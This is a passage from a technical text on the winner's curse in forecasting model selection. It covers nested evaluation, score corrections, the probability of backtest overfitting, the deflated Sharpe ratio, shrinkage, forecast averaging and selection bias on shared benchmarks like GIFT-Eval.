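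They also object that the method ignores how many candidates the forecaster tried. This matters a great deal if the forecaster uses the final period more than once, though a single use gives an unbiased score for any pool size. Suppose the first winner disappoints on the 20 held-back periods, and the forecaster tests a second, equally good model and reports the better result. If the two models' luck is independent, the reported error is too low by 0.56 standard errors on average, or 0.18. Reporting only the latest result doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster who stops if the first score is better than its true value, and otherwise reports the second, still understates the error by 0.40 standard errors on average, because only unlucky first scores are replaced.

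Holding data back works in forecasting because we eventually observe the outcome, whichever model made the forecast. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that splitting the data can fail when a second model has to fill in outcomes nobody observed, such as whether a refugee would have found work in another city. In the paper's simulation, no assignment of refugees to cities could beat a random one, yet the standard evaluation showed gains of around 60%.

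### Repeating the whole search at each origin

A single final period gives one result from one stretch of history. *Nested evaluation* repeats the exercise at several forecast origins. At each origin, the forecaster runs the entire search on the earlier data, including any choice of predictors or settings, retrains the winner on all of that data, and scores it on the block that follows. If $w_j$ is the winner at origin j and $\bar\ell_j(w_j)$ is its average loss on the next block, the estimate from J origins with equal blocks is

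$$\hat L_{\text{nested}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\bar\ell_j(w_j)$$

*How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020) follows this pattern, choosing hyperparameters inside each training sample. One of its two schemes imitates the outer comparison by expanding the training set over time and re-estimating the models every 12 months.

*Model validation in machine learning* points out that the winner can change from one origin to the next, because each search is independent. If the search picks candidate A at four origins and B at the fifth, and B is also the final choice, four fifths of the estimate describes A. Nested evaluation therefore measures how well the selection procedure works, and may be a poor guide to the final model's error. It also tends to overestimate error slightly, because the searches at early origins have less data.

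Ordinary cross-validation has a similar limitation even without a search. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for least-squares regression on independent data that it estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the model at hand. The usual confidence intervals are also too narrow, because the folds share training data. In an example with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. (Bates and colleagues propose a remedy that they call nested cross-validation, but it estimates the uncertainty of a score and doesn't repeat a search.)

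Repeating the search takes a lot of computation. With K candidates, J origins and I validation rounds inside each search, the estimate requires training J(IK + 1) models. For 50 candidates, ten origins and nine rounds, that is 4,510 models, compared with 451 for a single search followed by retraining. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) give the total for ordinary cross-validation with F folds, including the final model, as F²K + F + 1 in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*.

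With a time series and a fixed pool, the forecaster can avoid most of this computation. Suppose the forecaster cuts the series into ten blocks and runs the rolling-origin evaluation described earlier, which trains every candidate nine times. Those rounds already include every model and score that the nested results need, so no more training is required. The forecaster can take the leader after five rounds and look up its loss in the sixth, then take the leader after six and look up its loss in the seventh, and so on through the ninth. This gives four nested results. The shortcut fails for a search that uses earlier scores to propose new candidates, because the search would have tried different candidates at each origin.

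Nesting corrects only for choices made inside the inner search. In their study of series-wise cross-validation, Cerqueira and colleagues chose each network's settings in an inner loop and scored the network in an outer loop, then picked the best of ten networks by outer score. The winner's outer score was again the lowest of ten, so it could be too optimistic. They avoided relying on it by measuring the chosen network's error on the last two forecast horizons of every series, which they had withheld.

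Nested cross-validation is worth the extra computing for reporting a model's error, but much less so for choosing a model. Wainer and Cawley (2018) compared 12 learning algorithms on 115 datasets in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*. Ordinary cross-validation generally led to an algorithm about as good as the one selected by nested cross-validation, provided that the algorithms had few hyperparameters.

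### Correcting the score from the spread of the pool

McLatchie and Vehtari estimate the effect of luck from scores the forecaster already has. This takes seconds or minutes, while nested evaluation may take days. They measure each candidate's lead over a baseline model and estimate the spread of these leads, $\hat\sigma$, from the better half of the pool. They multiply the spread by Blom's approximation to the expected maximum, which is 2.33 for 50 candidates with their cautious setting. If the winner's lead is smaller than this product, they treat the candidates as practically equivalent and recommend averaging them instead of picking one.

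The same quantity can correct the winning score. In the running example, the spread is 0.141, so the correction is 2.33 × 0.141, or 0.33. Adding it to the average winning score of 0.68 gives 1.01, almost exactly the true loss of 1.00. The table applies the correction to the average winning score in three pools of 50 from earlier sections.

| Pool of 50 candidates | Winning score | After correction | Winner's true loss |
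|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent scores | 0.68 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Equally good, scores with a correlation of 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different in quality (τ = 0.10), independent scores | 0.61 | 1.01 | 0.87 |

Similar candidates cause no difficulty in the second pool, because their similarity has already narrowed the spread. The third pool is a more serious problem. Its spread comes partly from real differences in quality, so the correction removes the winner's real advantage along with its luck. A forecaster who can estimate the standard error s separately, from the variation in losses over time, should remove only the share s²/(s² + τ²) of the lead. Here the share is two thirds and the lead is 0.39, so removing 0.26 of the lead gives the correct error of 0.87.

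McLatchie and Vehtari apply a correction only in forward search, where they subtract 1.5 times the estimated effect of luck from the apparent gain at each step. The factor of 1.5 reflects a negative correlation between leave-one-out scores and true performance, reported for a single example. That factor would be too large for candidates trained in advance and scored on separate data. In the first pool, it would raise the estimate to 1.17.

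McLatchie and Vehtari also don't correct the winner's score when its lead exceeds the threshold. Even if the spread is known exactly, the best of K equally good, independent candidates exceeds the threshold about 40% of the time, so this rule will often fail to correct a lead that is due only to luck. They suggest that future work replace the hard threshold with a gradual one.

Their test for heavy tails fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the most extreme leads and estimates its shape parameter, k. A larger k means a heavier tail, and at 0.5 or above the variance is infinite. If the estimate is high, the forecaster should use nested evaluation or the bootstrap instead. The test cannot detect every problem, though. A pool with real differences in quality, like the third one in the table, can pass it easily.

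### Corrections from folds and resamples

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, treat each fold as a small selection problem of its own. With $V_{k,j}$ for candidate k's loss in fold j, and F folds, they estimate the optimism of the overall winner w as

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F}\left(V_{w,j}-\min_k V_{k,j}\right)$$

One example used gene measurements from 128 patients, with half the data for training. The best setting had a cross-validated error of 4.7% but an error of 8% on the other half. The correction added 2.7 points to the cross-validated error, for an estimate of 7.4%.

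The result depends heavily on the number of folds. With F folds, each has only 1/F of the data, so its scores are noisier by a factor of √F. For equally good candidates with independent, normal noise, the formula gives √F − 1 times the true optimism. This is about right with four folds, but 1.2 times the true value with five and 2.2 times with ten. Tibshirani and Tibshirani's simulations show a similar pattern for two flexible classifiers on 40 cases with 1,000 useless predictors, where the true error was 50%. The corrected errors for nearest neighbours and boosting were 57.7% and 55.2% with ten folds, and 52.4% and 51.1% with five. Three other classifiers came within about a percentage point of 50% with ten folds.

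Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that the corrected error is always between one and two times the original error. With one case per fold, some candidate will probably get each case right, and the correction then doubles the error. An error of 70% would become 140%, which is impossible.

Their own method resamples the choice instead. It starts from a table of cross-validated predictions, with a row for each observation and a column for each candidate:

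1. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement. On average this leaves out about 37% of the original rows.
2. Find the candidate with the lowest loss on the rows drawn.
3. Record that candidate's loss on the rows left out.
4. Repeat perhaps 1,000 times and average the recorded losses.

The bootstrap requires no retraining, and the middle 95% of the recorded losses serves as a confidence interval. In simulations with 20 to 1,000 cases and 50 to 2,000 candidates, the winner's uncorrected accuracy estimate was up to 17 percentage points too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap was slightly pessimistic, with accuracy estimates that averaged 1.3 points lower than nested cross-validation's and were 3.4 points lower in the worst setting, which had only 20 cases.

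These simulations used independent cases. In a time series, a period left out is often next to one that was drawn and is affected by similar chance errors, so some of the optimism remains. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a faster version that draws whole folds instead of rows. If the folds are consecutive blocks, this also keeps most neighbouring periods together. But with ten folds, only about 3.5 are left out each time, so the estimate depends on very few separate stretches of history.

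### The probability of backtest overfitting

The *probability of backtest overfitting* measures how often a selection rule fails, not how large the winner's error is. Bailey and colleagues define it as the probability that the candidate with the best past performance does worse than the median candidate on other data. They estimate it as follows:

1. Record every candidate's loss in every period, and cut the history into an even number of equal, consecutive blocks.
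2. Form every possible half from these blocks. The remaining blocks make up the other half.
3. Pick the candidate with the lowest average loss in the first half and find its rank in the second.
4. Count the share of splits in which that rank is below the median.

Sixteen blocks, the number they recommend for most cases, give 12,870 splits. Four blocks give only six, so the whole calculation fits on a page. Suppose that four candidates have these average losses:

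| Candidate | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 13 | 12 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| C | 14 | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 10 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Blocks used to check | Winner's rank there | Below the median? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A | 3, 4 | 4th | yes |
| 3, 4 | C | 1, 2 | 4th | yes |
| 1, 3 | A | 2, 4 | 2nd | no |
| 2, 4 | B | 1, 3 | 2nd | no |
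| 1, 4 | A | 2, 3 | 3rd | yes |
| 2, 3 | B | 1, 4 | 2nd | no |

The winner falls below the median in three of the six splits, so the estimate is 50%. All three failures came from A and C, but B, the winner over all four blocks, ranked second both times it was chosen. Like nested evaluation, the method tests the selection rule rather than the particular winner. Each choice also uses only half the history, so the estimate can overstate the risk of choosing with the full history.

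If all the candidates are equally good, the winner of one half has about a 50% chance of falling below the median in the other. Bailey and colleagues report probabilities near 100% for worthless trading strategies, but they first adjusted each simulated series so that its average return over the whole history was exactly zero. A strategy that made money in one half therefore had to lose it in the other. Without that adjustment, the 8,800 versions of a trading rule on random prices gave 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the figure fell to 13%.

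A value near 50% doesn't always mean that the winner is bad. Fifty equally excellent forecasters would produce it too.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a trading strategy's score for the number of strategies tried and for returns that aren't normally distributed. The calculation compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the best ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce. Let $\hat S$ be the winner's ratio per period over n periods, v the standard deviation of the ratios of all K strategies tried, $g_3$ the skewness of the winner's returns and $g_4$ their kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that equals 3 for normal returns. The deflated ratio is

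$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\hat S - v\,m_K)\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\hat S+\frac{g_4-1}{4}\hat S^2}}\right)$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum from the earlier table. Despite its name, the result is a probability between 0 and 1. The same calculation works for a forecaster's lead over a reference forecast, with the average loss difference divided by its standard deviation in place of the Sharpe ratio.

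Suppose the best strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily data, and its returns are roughly normal. Suppose also that the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies vary as much as they would if the strategies were worthless and independent.

| Number of strategies tried | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 50 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 54% |

A record that looks convincing after ten trials looks worthless after a thousand. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) reports a run on random prices in which the best strategy had a deflated ratio of 0.37 and lost money on later data.

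Requiring a deflated ratio of 95% is stricter than running an ordinary test at the 5% level. The formula subtracts the best score expected from luck alone, then assumes the remainder varies as much as a single strategy's score, but the best score of 50 varies less than half as much. If all 50 strategies are worthless and independent, the best reaches 95% only about 0.2% of the time. A cut-off of about 80% would correspond to a 5% test.

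### Time order, padding and missing trials

Both statistics make little use of time order. Shuffling the returns leaves the deflated ratio unchanged. If returns are positively autocorrelated, n should be the effective sample size, or the result will overstate certainty.

The method for calculating the probability of backtest overfitting keeps the order within each block, but most splits use later blocks to choose a model for earlier ones. In the four-block example, only one split follows chronological order, and the winner came last in it. Choosing models on later blocks doesn't leak future data into their forecasts if the models were trained only on earlier data, but it assumes that the next regime will resemble a mixture of past ones. Bailey and colleagues warn that the method cannot detect a change outside the data.

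The large number of splits also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Bailey and colleagues calculate that 16 blocks keep the standard error below half a percentage point, but their calculation assumes the splits are independent. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises the method for overlooking the strong correlation between splits. All 12,870 splits rearrange the same 16 blocks of history, so a different history could give a very different estimate.

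The choice of pool matters even more. In the four-block example, adding two very poor candidates with a loss of 20 in every block would lower the probability of overfitting from 50% to 33%, and adding four would lower it to zero. The same candidates would still win every split, but the median would be easier to beat. Bailey and colleagues warn against adding trials that are doomed to fail. Very poor strategies usually have the opposite effect on the deflated ratio, because they increase both v and K and so raise the threshold. Near-copies of a mediocre strategy can lower the threshold by reducing v, as in Gençay's experiments.

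Leaving trials out can distort both the deflated ratio and the probability of overfitting. A researcher who tried 1,000 strategies but reports only ten could raise the deflated ratio from the 54% in the table to 96%. Bailey and colleagues say that hiding trials also makes the probability of overfitting too low. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) logs every strategy that a language model proposes and requires the number of columns in the calculation to match the log. Bailey and colleagues would include only the final result of each guided search, because the early steps are often poor and would fill the pool with weak strategies. The deflated ratio still requires a count that reflects the whole search, so a forecaster may need a different list for each statistic.

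Trials that nobody recorded, such as those by a colleague who has left or by other teams using the same public data, can't be counted. Someone who inherits a model without its history can still score it on periods that arrive after it was chosen, which doesn't require knowing how many candidates were tried. But with monthly data, getting a standard error as small as the 0.14 in the running example would take 100 new months, or more than eight years.

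## Choosing more cautiously from a large pool

Estimating the winner's error more accurately doesn't change which model the forecaster picks. To get better forecasts, the forecaster has to change how they pick, and the most direct way is to reduce the noise in the candidates' scores.

### More data behind each score

Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, worked out how noisy the common schemes are when observations are independent and plentiful. Cross-validation is the least noisy, because it uses every observation once for validation. If a forecaster instead averages M random holdouts, each with a share α of the data, the variance of the score is larger by a factor of

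$$1+\frac{1-\alpha}{M\alpha}$$

A single 20% holdout has five times the variance of cross-validation, and averaging five such holdouts lowers this to 1.8 times. The single holdout's standard error is therefore more than twice that of cross-validation, and so is the expected optimism among equally good candidates. In this theory, repeating cross-validation with new folds does not reduce the variance further, but in small samples it can still help by averaging over different random assignments of observations to folds.

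A forecaster who scores in time order can instead add forecast origins. Suppose a series has 100 periods and the forecaster scores one-step forecasts on the last 20. Starting at period 41 triples the validation data and cuts the standard error by about 40% if the losses are independent. This requires more training, and the early rounds train the candidates on as few as 40 periods. Retraining more often within the last 20 periods adds no new outcomes, so it reduces the standard error much less.

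Related series are another source of data. A retailer with many shops can average each candidate's loss over all of them. But shops that go through the same recessions share some of their luck, which limits the gain, just as a single regime limits the value of more periods. If the luck in any two shops has a correlation of 0.2, 50 shops count as fewer than five independent ones. Averaging over 50 shops lowers the standard error in the running example from 0.141 to 0.066, and averaging over a thousand would lower it only to 0.063.

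Averaging also selects the same model for every shop, even where another candidate is better. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) offers a compromise for comparing two classifiers. Its model analyses cross-validation results from many datasets together, so the estimated difference between the classifiers on each dataset also uses results from the others. These estimates had smaller errors than those based on each dataset alone.

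### Remedies in the overtuning study

Schneider and colleagues used their search records to estimate how much several remedies reduce overtuning. The percentages below come from their fitted models. The last column covers only searches with some overtuning.

| Remedy | Compared with | Odds of any overtuning | Relative size of overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random holdouts | one holdout | −23% | −27% |
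| Five-fold cross-validation | one holdout | −25% | −27% |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | one holdout | −38% | −39% |
| 1,000 observations | 500 observations | −24% | −12% |
| 5,000 observations | 500 observations | −47% | −34% |
| Bayesian optimization with HEBO | random search | +9% | −26% |
| Bayesian optimization with SMAC3 | random search | +21% | −23% |
| Reshuffled splits, all settings | fixed splits | +4% | +5% |
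| Reshuffled splits, holdout scored by AUC | fixed splits | −23% | −24% |

(AUC measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.)

More data and repeated cross-validation help most, and they also reduce selection loss. For the elastic net, scored by accuracy on 500 observations, the fitted selection loss is 0.011 with one holdout and about 0.003 with repeated cross-validation, which trains 25 models per configuration instead of one. Schneider and colleagues suggest avoiding some of that training by dropping candidates that do badly on the first few folds.

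Bayesian optimization made overtuning slightly more frequent but smaller. HEBO also had a slightly lower selection loss than random search, while SMAC3's was about the same. One possible reason is that these programs fit a smooth model to the scores, which evens out some of the noise. A forecaster can also use the smooth model's predictions, instead of the raw scores, to make the final choice. Doing so further improved the chosen models in a 2018 study by Julien-Charles Lévesque, which tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets.

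Lévesque also tried holding back a separate set of data for the final choice among the leading settings. This made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for the search.

Early stopping reduced overtuning less than one might expect. Schneider and colleagues tested a rule from Makarova and colleagues that compares the improvement that still seems possible with the noise in the cross-validation score. The rule reduced the relative size of overtuning by about 24%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 10% to 36%. They tested it only on HEBO with five-fold cross-validation, where overtuning was already mild, so there was little to reduce. Stopping early can also miss better configurations, and nobody has an unbiased estimate of the noise that the rule depends on.

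### Why reshuffling can help

Reshuffling gives every candidate its own random split. That seems a mistake, because shared luck cancels out when the forecaster compares candidates. Viakhirev and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of test items, scoring all candidates on the same items gives markedly less optimistic results than scoring each on separate items.

Reshuffling increased optimism in the overtuning study. With a holdout scored by AUC, it widened the gap between the winner's validation and test results by 0.055 but lowered selection loss by 0.006.

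Nagler and colleagues explain this by noting that neighbouring settings tend to be lucky or unlucky together when they are scored on the same split. A whole region of poor settings can then look good while all the settings near the best one look bad. Reshuffling the split for each candidate breaks up these regions. With a 20% holdout, it cuts the correlation between two candidates' scores to a fifth of its former value, so at least one of the many good settings near the optimum will probably be lucky. Reshuffling helps when the scores are noisy and many settings are nearly as good as the best. If a fixed split helps or hurts all the candidates about equally, there are no lucky regions, and reshuffling only makes the comparison noisier.

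In their experiments, reshuffled holdout chose models about as good as those from ordinary five-fold cross-validation, using a fifth of the training runs. Reshuffling barely affected cross-validation, which scores every observation with or without it. Reshuffling usually made results worse on small samples scored by log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

Both the theory and the experiments assume independent cases. In a time series, separate splits could mean scoring one candidate on a recession and another on a boom.

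### The simplest candidate within one standard error

Other remedies keep the scores but don't automatically pick the lowest. Ng's LOOCVCV picks a candidate further down the ranking. A more popular method is the one-standard-error rule, which Leo Breiman and colleagues proposed for choosing the size of a decision tree. The rule picks the simplest candidate whose score is within one standard error of the best. With F folds, the standard error is the standard deviation of the best candidate's fold scores divided by √F.

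*The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) tested the rule on simulated regressions. The standard error formula is unreliable because the folds share training data, and in some settings its estimate was more than double or less than half the true value. With the lasso, a linear method that sets some coefficients to zero, the rule usually identified the relevant predictors better than choosing the lowest score did. But the models it chose often predicted worse, so it is a poor choice for someone who only wants accurate forecasts.

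The rule can be very cautious. In a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), the rule chose models half the size of those with the lowest error. This was like tuning the lasso with only about 23% of the data for training.

Some of this caution comes from ignoring the correlation between scores. A modified rule multiplies the standard error by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the scores of the best candidate and the simpler one. In the running example with r = 0.95, the allowance falls from 0.141 to 0.032. The original rule would accept a simple candidate that scored 14 percentage points worse, although the data are sufficient to detect much smaller differences.

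*Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) compared the two versions when choosing how many resonances, or peaks, to fit to nuclear data. The original rule gave far too few, while the modified rule came close to the true number. The modified rule had some advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose its threshold to give nearly unbiased results.

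Both versions require ranking the models by simplicity. Regressions are easy to rank by their number of predictors, but there is no clear way to say whether a random forest is simpler than a small neural network.

### Shrinking scores toward the family's mean

Shrinkage does not require such an order. The formula that corrects for unequal noise pulls each score toward the average of the whole pool. If the candidates fall into several families, a forecaster can instead pull each score toward its family's mean. Each score then keeps a share τ²/(τ² + s²) of its distance from that mean, where τ is now the spread of true losses within the family.

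Suppose a forecaster tries five smoothing methods and 200 neural networks. Within each family, the scores have a variance of 0.0125. Judging by how much the losses vary over time, noise accounts for 0.0100 of that variance, which leaves 0.0025 for real differences. The weight on each candidate's own score is therefore 0.0025/0.0125, or 0.2.

| | Smoothing methods | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
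| Candidates | 5 | 200 |
| Family's mean score | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Best score | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Estimate after shrinkage | 0.92 | 1.04 |

The best network has the lowest score, but the best smoothing method has a lower estimated loss. With 200 tries, even a mediocre family of models should produce a score near 0.79.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) uses the same kind of shrinkage to correct the results of randomised experiments, pulling every option toward the overall mean. According to the paper, the estimate of τ is unreliable when there are few options, and shrinkage undervalues an option that really is far better than the rest. In the example, there are too few smoothing methods (five) to estimate their spread, so the forecaster would have to use the networks' spread instead.

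Models in the same family can also share luck. If all 200 networks benefited from the same calm period, their mean error is too low as well, and adding more networks won't correct it. The forecaster should then shrink the family means toward each other too.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that shrinkage shifts the advantage from candidates with noisy scores to those with precise ones. A promising learner with only a few scored forecasts will therefore rarely win under shrinkage. Scoring it at more origins would give it a fairer test.

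### Keeping the reference unless the lead is clear

A forecaster can also keep the reference forecast as the default and replace it only if the winner leads by at least c standard errors of the difference. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) uses a rule of this kind to choose between two versions of one method. It discusses c = 1, as in the one-standard-error rule, and c = 1.6, roughly a one-sided test at the 5% level. It also states that no value of c is right in principle.

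Both values are for a single rival. With 50 independent rivals, the threshold must be about 3.1 standard errors to keep the chance of a false switch at 5%. A candidate with a true lead of two standard errors would then pass only about 14% of the time.

Such a high threshold makes sense if the new model is expensive to run or hard to explain. If switching has neither drawback, the forecaster will do better on average by switching whenever the winner's shrunken loss estimate is lower than the reference model's expected loss.

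### Averaging instead of choosing

When many candidates are about equally good, the forecaster doesn't have to choose. If K forecasts have the same mean squared error σ² and every pair of their errors has correlation r, their equal-weight average has a mean squared error of

$$\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{K}\right)$$

If 50 candidates each have a true loss of 1.00 and their errors are correlated at 0.9, the average of their forecasts has a loss of 0.90. Deciding in advance to use this average also keeps its score free of selection bias.

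Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, shows why choosing by fit does so badly in this situation. Fitting a model's parameters makes it match the sample better than the ideal parameter values would, by an amount η. Hansen proved that in large samples, the fitted model's expected performance on new data of the same length falls short of the ideal model's by the same η. This is worse than ordinary luck, because a larger η makes a model fit the sample better but lowers its expected performance on new data. If many models are about equally good, the one with the best fit probably has a large η.

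In Hansen's example, up to 20 regressions each use one predictor, and none of the predictors matters. With 100 observations and 20 models, the expected sums of squared errors on 100 new observations are:

| Forecast | Expected sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| No predictor | 100.0 |
| One model picked at random | 101.0 |
| Model with the best fit | 104.9 |
| Model with the worst fit | 100.0 |
| Equal-weight average of all 20 | 100.05 |

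The last figure isn't in Hansen's paper but follows from the same assumptions. Averaging divides every spurious coefficient by 20, which is strong shrinkage here, but it would shrink a real effect just as much. If one predictor could cut the sum from 125 to 100, averaging would cut it only to about 123, while the model with the best fit would nearly always be the right one.

Hansen also forecast 131 American economic series a year ahead. For each series, he started with a simple model and added the one predictor, from a pool of 260, that most improved the fit from 1960 to 1994. For unemployment, the added predictor cut the average squared error in that period from 1.02 to 0.55, but raised it after 1994 from 0.26 to 0.56. Later forecasts got worse for seven of the nine main series.

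The result concerns fit to the training data. When a model scores well on separate validation data by luck, that advantage disappears in new data but doesn't become a disadvantage. Leave-one-out scores fall between these two cases because the same observations are used to train and score the models.

### Fitted weights and their errors

Equal weights do badly when some candidates are poor. If two forecasts have uncorrelated errors and mean squared errors of 1 and 4, their simple average has a mean squared error of 1.25, which is worse than the better forecast alone. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would reduce it to 0.80.

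*Stacking* estimates such weights from the data. *When and when not to use optimal model averaging* (Schomaker and Heumann, 2018) describes the usual version, which picks the non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimize cross-validated error. With enough data, the combination is at least as good as the best single candidate.

The objection to fitting weights is that it is itself a search. Susmann and Chambaz treat every set of weights as a separate candidate for the discrete super learner. With 50 forecasts and weights in steps of 0.1, there are about 63 billion candidates. For 1,000 observations, the union bound's margin grows from 0.062 for the 50 forecasts alone to 0.120 for all the weighted combinations.

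Economists have found for decades that weights designed to be optimal often forecast worse than equal weights, a result they call the *forecast combination puzzle*. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that when James Stock and Mark Watson compared weighting schemes in 2004, the best schemes often adapted little or not at all to the data.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) sets out the standard explanation, which is that estimating the weights can only add error if the best weights are equal. Suppose that the forecast errors are normal and independent over n periods, and that the forecaster fits the weights by least squares, requiring only that they sum to one. The expected squared error then rises by a fraction (K − 1)/(n − K), where K is the number of forecasts. With 100 periods, the increase is 1% for two forecasts, 10% for ten and 98% for 50.

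*Forecast combinations* (2022) cites work by Graham Elliott showing that even the best weights often improve on equal ones by too little to offset the error in estimating them. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that the series may change, so that weights suited to the past no longer suit the future.

These are arguments against fitting many free weights, but fitting a few can be worthwhile. In the example with errors of 1 and 4, the right weights reduce the loss by 0.45, and estimating them from 100 periods adds back less than 0.01. In larger pools, requiring non-negative weights or pulling them toward equality limits this added loss. A forecaster with hundreds of similar candidates could also average the forecasts within each family and then fit weights to the family averages.

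### Weighting experts as the data arrive

Another approach updates the weights after every period, without fitting them to the whole history. Learning theorists call the candidates *experts*. Each starts with the same weight, and the forecaster gives more to those with lower losses so far. For squared error, with all forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, a suitable rule is

$$w_{k,t} \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{u<t}\ell_{k,u}\right)$$

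The combined forecast is the weighted average. Its *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single candidate in hindsight.

To bound the regret, let $S_{k,t}$ be candidate k's total loss after t periods and let $W_t$ be the average of $\exp(-S_{k,t}/2)$ over all K candidates. On this range, $\exp(-(y-p)^2/2)$ is a concave function of the forecast p. By Jensen's inequality, the combined forecast's loss in period t is then at most $-2\ln(W_t/W_{t-1})$. Adding up T periods gives

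$$\text{total loss} \le -2\ln W_T \le \min_k S_{k,T} + 2\ln K$$

The last step holds because $W_T$ is at least the best candidate's term divided by K.

The total regret is at most 7.8 for 50 candidates and 17.0 for 5,000, however long the series is. The proof doesn't rely on probability, so the guarantee holds even if the data are autocorrelated, change regime or are chosen by an adversary. Follow the Leader has no such guarantee because it puts all its weight on one candidate.

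The guarantee is weak for short series. A regret of 7.8 over 100 months averages 0.078 a month, which is large if typical errors are 0.1 and squared errors are therefore about 0.01. Over 10,000 hours, the same regret averages less than 0.001 an hour. The forecaster also has to keep all K models running, and the guarantee is only relative to the best of them, which may still forecast poorly.

### Limiting the pool in advance

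Leaving candidates out before scoring them uses no validation data, but the reasons have to come from elsewhere, such as results on similar series, because dropping candidates after seeing their scores is part of the search. Thinning a fine grid of settings loses little, since neighbouring settings make nearly the same forecasts.

Dropping a whole family is riskier. Suppose a forecaster has one trusted model and is considering a second from a doubtful family. Experience suggests that its loss will be 0.10 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so it has about a 25% chance of being better. If the forecaster includes it and picks the lower score, the average effect depends on how noisy the comparison is:

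| Standard error of the difference in scores | Average change in true loss from including the doubtful model |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.020 |
| 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.30 | +0.013 |

Discarding the family does more harm than good when the comparison is precise, but it is better than choosing by raw score when the comparison is noisy. If the forecaster shrank the measured difference toward the expected 0.10 before choosing, keeping the family would do no harm in either case.

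A forecaster who plans to average models has more reason to keep a doubtful family. Suppose the trusted model has a mean squared error of 1.00 and the doubtful one has 1.10. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the equal-weight average has a mean squared error of 0.79. Averaging the trusted model with an equally accurate setting of the same learner, whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 with the trusted model's, reduces the mean squared error only to 0.98.

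## Selection bias in shared forecasting benchmarks

Unlike a forecaster working alone, nobody knows how many candidates are in the pool on a *benchmark suite*, a public collection of series and scoring rules that many teams use to compare models. The GIFT-Eval suite has 97 configurations, each a combination of dataset, sampling frequency and forecast horizon. In September 2026 its leaderboard had 129 complete entries. Each entry is one team's final choice, and the ranking doesn't show how many other models the team tried.

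### Counting unpublished attempts

Suppose that 100 teams each try 50 equally good, independent models on the same test data and publish only their best. The top published score is the best of 5,000, so it will be about 3.7 standard errors too good. Someone who counted only the 100 published entries would put the excess at about 2.5 standard errors.

An attempt belongs in this count if its test score could have affected what the team published. If a team picks one of its 50 models using only training data, then scores that model once on the test set, it adds one candidate to the pool.

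Data preparation adds candidates too. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz, 2026) combined 11 models with 16 ways of preparing the data on about 29,000 series from the M4 competition. A simple neural network had an average scaled error of 31.88 on the raw series and 2.21 after differencing and rescaling, almost the same as the best result for ARIMA, a classical method. Researchers who report a result for "the neural network" may therefore have tried 16 candidates.

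Galindo Padilha and colleagues also gave each model the preparation that turned out best for each series, which cut errors by about 27% to 87%. As they note, this improves every model by definition. Some of the gain is luck, because the best of 16 equally good, independent options looks 1.8 standard errors better than it is. Most of these series are quarterly with a horizon of eight quarters, so the standard errors are large.

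### Published, hidden and future test data

Benchmark organisers can publish the test data, hide it, or collect forecasts before the outcomes exist.

| Access rule | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Published test set | Disputes about how a score was computed | Unlimited private scoring, and training on the answers |
| Hidden test set with limited submissions | Reading the answers from the benchmark, and unlimited scoring | Slow learning from reported scores, and knowledge of the period from other sources |
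| Forecasts registered before the outcome | Any use of the outcomes in training or choosing | A lucky winner among many registered forecasts |

GIFT-Eval publishes its test data, and teams run the official scoring program themselves. The large collections of public series used to train some models may also unintentionally include a published test set. Galindo Padilha and colleagues therefore included only one large pretrained model, a version of Chronos-2 trained entirely on synthetic data.

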